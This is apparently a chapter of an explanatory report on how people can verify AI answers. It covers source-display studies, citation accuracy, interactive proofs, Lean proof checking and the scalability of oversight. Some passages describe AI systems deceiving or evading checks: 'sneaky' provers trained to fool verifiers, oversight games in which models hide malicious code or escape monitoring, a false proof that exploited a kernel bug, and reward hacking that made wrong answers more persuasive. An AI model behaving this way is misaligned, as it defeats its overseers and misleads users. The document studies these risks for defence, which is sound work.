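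| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Aid's verdict right | Aid's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected passages | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Showing people passages without a verdict helped them when the aid was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the aid was right but led to over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also led to over-reliance when the aid was wrong. Showing a verdict alone did not significantly harm people.

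The passages did no harm, which is a little surprising because the aid had selected them in a check that reached the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that the passages may still have been useful, or even correct, when the verdict was wrong. People could also open the full search results and see what the aid had left out.

The overall gain from passages is less certain than the pattern in the table. It was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the study compared nine displays against one control group. If those comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one display differed this much by luck would be nearly one in five. The difference between passages alone and passages with reasoning and verdicts was not significant. The study also reports accuracy instead of the false acceptance rate, so its results combine false sentences that people accepted with true ones they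 rejected.

Which display is better depends on how often the aid is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, people would do better with passages alone when the aid was right less than about 74% of the time, and better with the reasoning and verdicts when it was right more often. The aid was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. At that accuracy, people would do better still by copying its verdict every time, but they would then accept all of its mistakes.

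Another group saw two complete checks of each sentence. In one, the model argued that the sentence was accurate, and in the other, that it was not. This resembles a debate with one speech per side and no replies. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of people working alone. They did not over-rely on the aid, but they did not benefit when it was right either. They may have ignored the display, which had twice as much text as the next longest. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about what better debaters could do.

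### Combining the aid with people

Jain and colleagues also combined the aid's answers with people's, using the aid's where its confidence was high and people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. The aid alone was right on 87.7% of the whole set. With unaided people, the combination was right on 89.3%. When people saw the search results and passages, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%.

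Some of this last improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The arrangement leaves people exposed to the aid's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences the aid decided alone.

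In a later round, the same pool of people had improved, judging 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1% without help, and seeing passages no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

People with practice could presumably find good passages themselves, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The woman with the two medicines gets no practice, so the earlier round is probably a better guide to what an aid could do for her. However, the participants were paid to check and had read several warnings that the aid could be wrong. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce their over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts, which suggests carelessness was not the main cause.

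### Explanations and verification buttons

Earlier work found a similar difference between explanations and sources. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia passages as aids for checking claims. According to a summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people given the explanations checked claims faster than people given the passages, and about as accurately. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people became less accurate. Jain and colleagues note that the retrieved passages avoided this over-reliance. Explanations for both sides of a claim also reduced it, but made people more likely to reject the AI's correct judgments.

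All these participants were asked to check answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) studied people who had asked a question and might or might not check the answer. The 477 participants each put one prepared question to an AI health assistant, which replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. Some participants were given no way to verify the answer. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to click before continuing, or a button they could click to check whether evidence supported the answer.

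People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style weakening people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that one of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

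People who choose to click may already be more doubtful, so the optional button probably had less effect than this comparison suggests. The compulsory button avoids that problem. But the assistant gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether verification would also have made people doubt correct answers. It does suggest that a general warning adds little unless the user acts on it.

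### Citations that do not support the claim

Outside experiments, most sources people see are links that the answerer attaches to its own answer. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,610 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

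Overviews also gave no source for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where a mistake could do more harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. The support rates come from an automatic classifier, which agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted the 56.7% estimate for the classifier's errors.

A user may also learn less than she expects from finding that a page supports a statement. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and its accuracy, as graded by a model against criteria written by physicians. A cited page can support a false statement or fail to mention a true one. Errors in the model's grading might also have hidden a weak relation.

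Checking only that a cited source exists misses citations of real sources that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The source supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. When a different model graded the same citations, the unsupported share was 10.6%, so the measured error rate depends on which AI does the checking.

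*Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A reader who searched the files for one of those 47 would find it and might take that as confirmation.

A model can attach a citation to a statement that it did not take from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that the model's decision to add a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model may therefore find a citation for a claim it would have made anyway.

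### Using AI to check citations

A separate AI model can compare each claim with the cited page and flag mismatches. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper. An AI auditor caught all of these in each of three repetitions and flagged none of the unaltered citations. Another auditor caught every claim the researchers had stretched beyond its evidence.

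Planted errors may be easier to catch than those models make on their own. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a checker's threshold so that it caught 90% of mismatches made by pairing claims with unrelated passages from the same paper. At that threshold, the checker caught only 37% of the harder cases, in which people had judged that a passage did not support a claim. A stricter setting would catch more of them, but people would have to review more warnings.

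Systems can also catch some of their own mistakes. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined systems' claims about how closely earlier papers matched a research question. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims of a near match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 wrong claims, but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

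Checkers that split an answer into separate claims can miss errors in anything they leave out. *GANDR* (2026) tested a tool for checking legal answers on 148 such claims, which two legally trained annotators also labelled. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators considered unsupported, only partly supported or wrongly cited, and about 80% of its flags were justified. But the annotators saw only claims that the tool had extracted, so the test would not have counted any false claims that the tool left out.

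### The choice of passages

A genuine passage that supports a claim can still mislead if the aid has left out stronger evidence against the claim. Genuine pixels could mislead the judge in a similar way in the experiment with handwritten digits.

Users usually see only part of what a chat assistant's search returned, and the search itself may have been narrow. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with answers to the same 1,000 questions from one model per company. The search engines behind the assistants returned a limited number of results and favoured particular websites. Some claims in the answers came from search results that the assistants had read but not cited, so a user who opened every cited link would still not see the source of those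 claims.

Google's overviews also cite different sources than its ordinary search returns. Agnoli and colleagues report that, for the same health questions, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sources. The cited pages scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether the page names a qualified author or reviewer. This can happen without any intention to mislead, but the user still gets weaker evidence and doesn't know what she missed.

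Jain and colleagues tested only an aid that tried to be accurate. An aid that deliberately selected genuine but misleading quotations might do more harm, and the user would find this hard to notice because every quotation would match the original page. One remedy is to have another system search for the best opposing evidence. Source checking would then become a debate with verified quotations, the kind that helped judges most in the experiments with hidden stories.

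### Sources that are wrong or machine-written

Sometimes the passage supports the claim and both are wrong. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact published articles about those claims. Even when a reliable correction exists, an assistant evidently may fail to find it or may still rely on the original claim.

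Some people also publish material to influence AI answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes growing concern that propagandists flood the web with text for assistants to retrieve, and cites work showing that Russian disinformation had reached Western AI systems this way. A source checker that counts how many pages agree with a claim would be especially vulnerable, because one organisation can produce many pages.

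Other sources are written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the distinct pages the four systems cited, a detector classified about 16% as AI-written. Google's AI Overviews may favour such pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kakimov and others of questions that could affect people's health or finances. The overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for how highly the search engine had ranked them.

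Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page may be accurate. But if a model similar to the answerer wrote the page, relying on it carries the same risk of shared errors as asking that model for a second opinion. The woman might find a web page that agrees with the assistant about her medicines and reasonably assume a pharmacist wrote it.

### How often people open the sources

Cited sources are of little use for checking an answer if the user never opens them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. A usability study described by The Decoder found higher rates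 for links inside overviews, 7.4% on desktop and 19% on phones.

Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, and Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources. But people seem to open few sources even when they are trying to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12%, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

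An automatic checker that caught only 37% of unsupported citations would still find more of them than a reader who opened 12% of the links and noticed every mismatch. The reader could look at the passages the checker flagged, but would have to trust it about the rest.

Some people check a chatbot's answers often but rarely use the links it provides. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded the pages they visited with a browser extension. Eighty-two participants consulted a non-AI website for all six questions, while 63 never did. Only 1% of the non-AI pages visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Most people who checked apparently preferred to run their own search, which at least avoids relying on the chatbot's choice of sources.

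Visiting more websites did not make people measurably more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The test was hard because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict. They used the most common misleading answer from the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a search could easily seem to confirm the mistake. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the effect was not significant for questions where the chatbot was wrong.

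The people who trusted chatbots most were much less likely to visit other websites, and they did worse when the chatbot was wrong. An aid that users must click to see will therefore mostly reach people who already have doubts. Jain and colleagues displayed the relevant passage beside each claim, which removes the need to click and so might also reach someone like the woman with the two medicines, who saw no reason to doubt the answer. She would still have to read the passage and notice that it was about a different medicine.

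## Checks that need no trust in an AI

A source checker can mislead a user through its choice of passages. Two kinds of check avoid this without requiring an AI to be honest or right. On some questions, the user can choose what to check, using a method that has a known chance of exposing a false answer however the AI replies. On others, an ordinary computer program can check the whole argument.

### Interactive proofs

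In a 1989 paper, Shafi Goldwasser and others set out the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a far more powerful prover. In a standard example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and would answer correctly ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 attempts.

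The man never sees the colours, but he doesn't have to trust his friend, because she can't reliably fool him without seeing the coin. An interactive proof needs two properties. Soundness means that a false claim rarely passes, whatever the prover does. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim nearly always succeeds.

The theorem about debate belongs to the same body of theory, but it relies on a second AI to find the lie. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that the two systems may not be equally able and that both may be untruthful. It offers single-prover methods for calculations that draw on human judgments or on the web, which earlier ones could not handle. These methods work only under certain conditions. In one version, the result has to stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments or web results are wrong.

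### Checking a conference schedule

In that work, the checker is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a person and allows for her mistakes.

In the paper's main example, an AI drafts a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement: each session has to suit its speakers and its room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. She then picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose she picks the requirement that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the records show that Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 but Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails whatever explanation the AI gives, and that one failure is enough to reject the schedule. Because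 she wrote the list before the conversation began, the AI can't steer her away from the conflict.

Accepting the schedule takes more work. If it violates one of 20 requirements, checking one at random misses the violation 95% of the time. If she makes 60 independent checks, they all miss it about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60).

But she can make a mistake on any of the 60 checks. If she does each one correctly 99% of the time, she gets all 60 right only about 55% of the time, so she might reject a good schedule almost half the time. The AI can also cause a good schedule to be rejected by citing the wrong record. If it also cites the right record for each check 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance of acceptance falls to about 30%.

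Slips can let a false claim through as well. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Zhang and colleagues show that

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

With *q* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.99, the limit is 0.9505 per check and 4.8% over 60 checks, compared with 4.6% over 60 checks for someone who never makes a mistake. Her mistakes mostly lead her to reject good schedules and hardly weaken her protection against a bad one.

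With only 20 requirements, the organiser would do better to check each of them once. She would then miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time, and a good schedule would pass at least 82% of the time. Random checks make sense when the list is too long to check in full, or when any false claim would fail a large share of the checks. If every bad schedule violated at least 5 of the 20 requirements, 11 random checks would cut the risk of accepting one to 4.2%. She can't assume that many violations, because a single conflict makes the claim false.

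Long lists are hard to sample for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for 100 requirements, a person who checks correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If she instead follows up suspicious entries from the conversation in four rounds out of five on average, and checks at random in the rest, the number rises to 1,663. Her follow-up questions don't count toward the guarantee, because the AI's replies may have influenced which ones she asked.

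### Testing a matrix product

A much better check exists for some claims. For example, multiplying two large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) takes a lot of arithmetic, but in 1977 Rusins Freivalds found a quick way to test whether someone else's answer is right.

Suppose an AI multiplies A by B and reports the result as C:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
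| True product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| C, as the AI reports it | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

The user picks a random list of zeros and ones, say (0, 1). She multiplies B by the list, which gives (6, 8), and then A by that result, which gives (22, 50). Multiplying C by the same list gives (22, 51), so C is wrong. If she had picked (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43) and she would have missed the error.

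Two of the four possible lists expose this mistake. Freivalds' test catches any wrong product at least half the time. When a product is wrong, the list has at least one entry whose value always affects the difference between the two sides, so at most one of that entry's two possible values can make the sides match. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss a wrong product is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each test takes about 6 million additions and multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes about 2 billion.

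A single conflict in the schedule shows up in one check out of 20, but a single wrong number in a matrix shows up in half of all tests. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to show when several small checks can work better than one large one. They aim to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a right one at most 10% of the time. For matrices with 20 rows and columns, five is the only number of Freivalds tests that meets both targets. A person who runs five tests accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and rejects a right one at most 8.9% of the time. Someone who multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort may accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target.

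These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people work. If direct multiplication is only half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it also meets both targets.

### Simulations without people

No people took part in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out such checks. The simulations draw mainly on *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc and colleagues, 2026), in which one model defends an answer and another challenges the weakest part of the defense before accepting or rejecting the answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder still. The table shows how often the checking model accepted the first answer unchanged.

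| Answerer / checker | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
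| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to challenge the wrong ones. The strong GPQA results in *Trust but Verify* came from physics and chemistry, where the checker had enough knowledge to keep challenging answers over many rounds.

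Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model, but this difference could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's unintentional mistakes, probably because many of the deliberate errors were on questions that were easy for Haiku.

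None of this is an interactive proof, because Haiku chose its own questions and judged the replies itself. It did not draw the questions at random from a complete list, and no test had a known probability of catching a wrong answer. An answerer with a better strategy might get wrong answers past Haiku far more often, so a user who relied on Haiku's verdict would again be trusting an AI.

### Proof checkers

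Software can do all the checking for a mathematical claim. Lean, a widely used proof checker, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that programs are correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language where every term has an exact definition. A small fixed program, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by one of a few permitted rules. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof. There are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000, so unless the kernel has a bug, no person or AI, however capable, can get Lean to accept a proof that there are 170.

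In October 2026 an OpenAI system used such a proof to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine *n* switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings can take 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's method needs a number of steps that grows roughly like

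2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where *K* is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*.

OpenAI did not formalise everything in its paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean proof covers a method for counting all the solutions when each condition mentions at most a fixed number of switches, along with limits on the method's running time and memory. But the running time in the Lean proof has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, so only the written argument supports the paper's tighter limit. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

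*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) compares the Lean statement with the intended result and finds the statement correct for the weaker limit. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation a month after the announcement. People who distrust Lean can read these proofs instead.

Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The proof is valid, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that a computer can now plan a conference faster.

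### What a Lean check leaves open

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) says that Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

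De Moura concludes that a second checker is still valuable, because the false proof had to exploit a different bug in each program, but that users need current versions of both. The website Go Check Yourself took this precaution with another OpenAI proof, about how fast matrix multiplication can be in principle. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that both checkers accepted the proof.

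A Lean file can also run without containing a complete proof, because its writer can mark a step as unfinished or add axioms. Software can detect both. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a tool called Comparator, which confirms that a file proves exactly a given statement using only Lean's three standard axioms.

People don't always run such tests. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written code needs testing before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had tested it systematically by mid-November. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

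No tool can settle whether the formal statement matches what the user asked for. Suppose a conference organiser wants proof that no speaker has overlapping sessions. An AI might write this in Lean as "no speaker has two sessions with the same starting time" and prove it. Lean would accept the proof, but a speaker could still have a session that starts at 10:15 while their earlier one is still running.

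When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on it, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore it, provided that the theorem stated in Lean is the right one.

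The statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so a person has much less to read. Maier found the statement for the matrix result short and readable, although the paper is 111 pages long. But most people can't read Lean, and if they ask an AI to explain the statement, they have to trust its explanation. To avoid that, they would need a person who knows both Lean and the subject.

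### Training answerers to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train an answerer to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In repeated rounds, they trained small models to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the small models would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool them.

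During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the small models became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately as training went on, even though Kirchner and colleagues had trained the provers against small models rather than people. This result is more encouraging than that of the approval training Wen and colleagues studied, which made wrong answers harder for people to catch.

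However, people became worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions, which the training had made more deceptive. The method makes honest answers easier to check, but a user can't tell from a clear solution which kind of prover wrote it, and the method doesn't limit which wrong answers a dishonest model can persuade her to accept.

Newer work on self-proving models comes closer to such a limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Amit and others in which a fixed, hand-written program queries the trained model about each answer. The program has to reject false answers from any prover, not just from the model in training. Training affects only how often the model can prove a right answer to the program, which the researchers measure as an average over many questions. If training goes badly, the program accepts fewer answers, but a false one is still unlikely to pass. The method works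 only for tasks where someone can write such a program.

### Questions with no such check

Most of what people ask an AI can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false and that a person has some way to test. They exclude preferences, creative work, contested judgments and questions whose evidence isn't available. A program can confirm that the figures in a government's budget add up, but not that the budget will reduce unemployment. It can also confirm that no two tasks in a building plan need the same crane on the same day, but not that the builders will finish on time, because that depends on the weather, the suppliers and much else that nobody can fully list as requirements.

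The woman with the two medicines has the same difficulty. There is no complete list of the ways they could harm her to sample at random, and no formal definition of "safe" for Lean to work with. She could answer a narrower question without any AI, such as whether a public database of drug interactions lists the pair. A warning there would give her good reason not to combine them, but a missing entry wouldn't show that the combination is safe, because it might mean that nobody has studied it.

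## Whether the aids keep pace with stronger answerers

When no random test or proof checker can settle a question, a user mostly has to rely on aids that are themselves AI. These aids can keep protecting her only if they improve along with the answerers. The evidence so far is mixed. More capable models write better critiques, but their answers are also harder to criticise. Such models also tend to make more similar mistakes, and practised fact-checkers stopped gaining from passages that had helped them earlier.

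### What a more capable overseer can miss

An aid can be more capable than the answerer and still miss something. Paul Christiano has written about one reason, the informed oversight problem. While producing an answer, an AI may notice or use something that the answer doesn't reveal. An overseer who sees only the answer may then misjudge it, however capable the overseer is.

One-way functions, which are quick to run forwards but practically impossible to run backwards, are an example. One of them, SHA-256, turns any text into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Suppose the task is to produce a string that is SHA-256's output for some 100-digit binary input beginning with 111. The answerer picks such an input, runs the function and hands over the output. The overseer can't tell this string from a random one, because doing so would require running the function backwards.

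In this case the answerer can show the input, which anyone can check quickly. If the task is instead to produce a string that does *not* come from any such input, an honest answerer that picked its digits at random has nothing to show as proof, and a dishonest one can submit a string that does come from such an input with little risk.

Something similar happens in ordinary work. A programmer who makes a program misbehave on one rare input knows which input it is, while a reviewer has to search for it. An assistant that summarises twenty documents may leave out the one that contradicts the rest, and a checker that reads only the summary can't see the omission.

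One remedy is to let the overseer see the answerer's reasoning as well as its answer. But the overseer has to understand that reasoning, and the written version may omit some of what influenced the answer. A user's aid often gets only the answer. The problem is milder for the woman with the two medicines, because a good aid could work out that the combination is dangerous without knowing how the assistant reached its answer. It is worst when the quality of an answer depends on how the answerer produced it.

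### Estimating an overseer's chances

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's chance of success depends on its own ability and that of the system it oversees. They tested 14 language models in four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight. One game was debate, with the judge as the overseer. The others involved a player who conceals a hostile role from a group, a programmer who hides malicious code, and an AI that tries to escape from the company monitoring it.

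They rated the models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer should win 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating. An overseer rated 1,200 should beat an opponent rated 1,300 about 36% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)) ≈ 0.36. An overseer 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time.

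These ratings measure ability at one role in one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. More general ability doesn't always raise a model's game rating, because a model needs some minimum ability to play at all and can't improve once it plays perfectly. Between those points, the researchers assumed that game rating rises in a straight line with general ability. The slope of that line is the number of game rating points a model gains for each point of general ability.

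How much general ability helped each side varied greatly between tasks. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning as debaters. With malicious code, general ability helped the models hiding the code much more than those looking for it.

A constant gap in general ability therefore doesn't guarantee constant protection. Suppose an overseer and a more capable opponent start out evenly matched in a game, and both then gain 200 points of general ability. If the overseer gains half a game point for each general point and the opponent gains a whole one, the opponent pulls ahead by 100 game points. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, even though the general gap is the same. If the two rates are swapped, it rises to 64%. In three of the four games, including debate, the overseer gained more game points per general point than the opponent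 did, so at a constant gap overseers should do better as both sides improve. In the game with malicious code, they should do worse.

The more capable models' advantage there came from being more likely to write malicious code that worked, not from disguising it better. Overseers caught working malicious code from stronger and weaker models about equally often. This makes the result less alarming, because the advantage might level off once every model can do the basic task.

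Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance that a trusted model can successfully oversee a far more capable one. The overseer can work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model that then helps check the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each side gains one game point per general point. If the opponent has 400 more general points, the advantage disappears and overseeing it in a single stage has a 50% chance of success. With two stages of 200 points, each stage has a 76% chance, which gives 58% overall. With three equal stages, the overall chance falls to 56%.

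At a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages for each game, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These rates are not reliable forecasts for current systems. The 14 models were less than 300 points apart, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. The models are also old, and they tried to deceive only because they were instructed to.

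A person's ability doesn't rise with each new AI release, so the gap in general ability between her and the AI keeps widening. If the debate result holds for human judges, stronger debaters would make her neither better nor worse at judging.

### Which aids a user can obtain

If the woman's assistant runs on the best model on the market, the only equally capable aid may be another copy of that model or a related model from the same developer. Such an aid is likely to share many of the assistant's mistakes. A rival company's best model may come close in ability, but it could still make many of the same mistakes even though it was developed separately.

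Open-weight models give her another kind of independence, because she or an organisation she trusts can run one without relying on the company that made the answerer. But they are less capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

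The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and fell another 29 days behind over the next month. Earlier releases show no clear trend towards catching up. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. In cybersecurity, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An aid that is nearly up to date in general may therefore be further behind on a user's subject.

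An aid that lags by a few months can still be useful. Much weaker wardens still gave some protection in the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, and a model three months behind the best may well answer far more pharmacology questions correctly than the woman could. The lag matters most on questions that only the newest models can answer, where an older aid can help little.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If progress became twice as fast, a model three months behind would trail by as much progress as used to take six months.

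Laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This makes little difference to someone who uses a public assistant, but when a laboratory publishes an answer from a model that nobody else can use, outsiders have no equally capable aid to check it with. They may have a proof checker for mathematical results, but for a medical or economic claim they would have to rely on weaker models and human experts.

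### Answerers trained against a check

An answerer can also get better at passing a particular check through reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. The models that Wen and colleagues studied in 2024 seemed to do this, since training them for human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to people.

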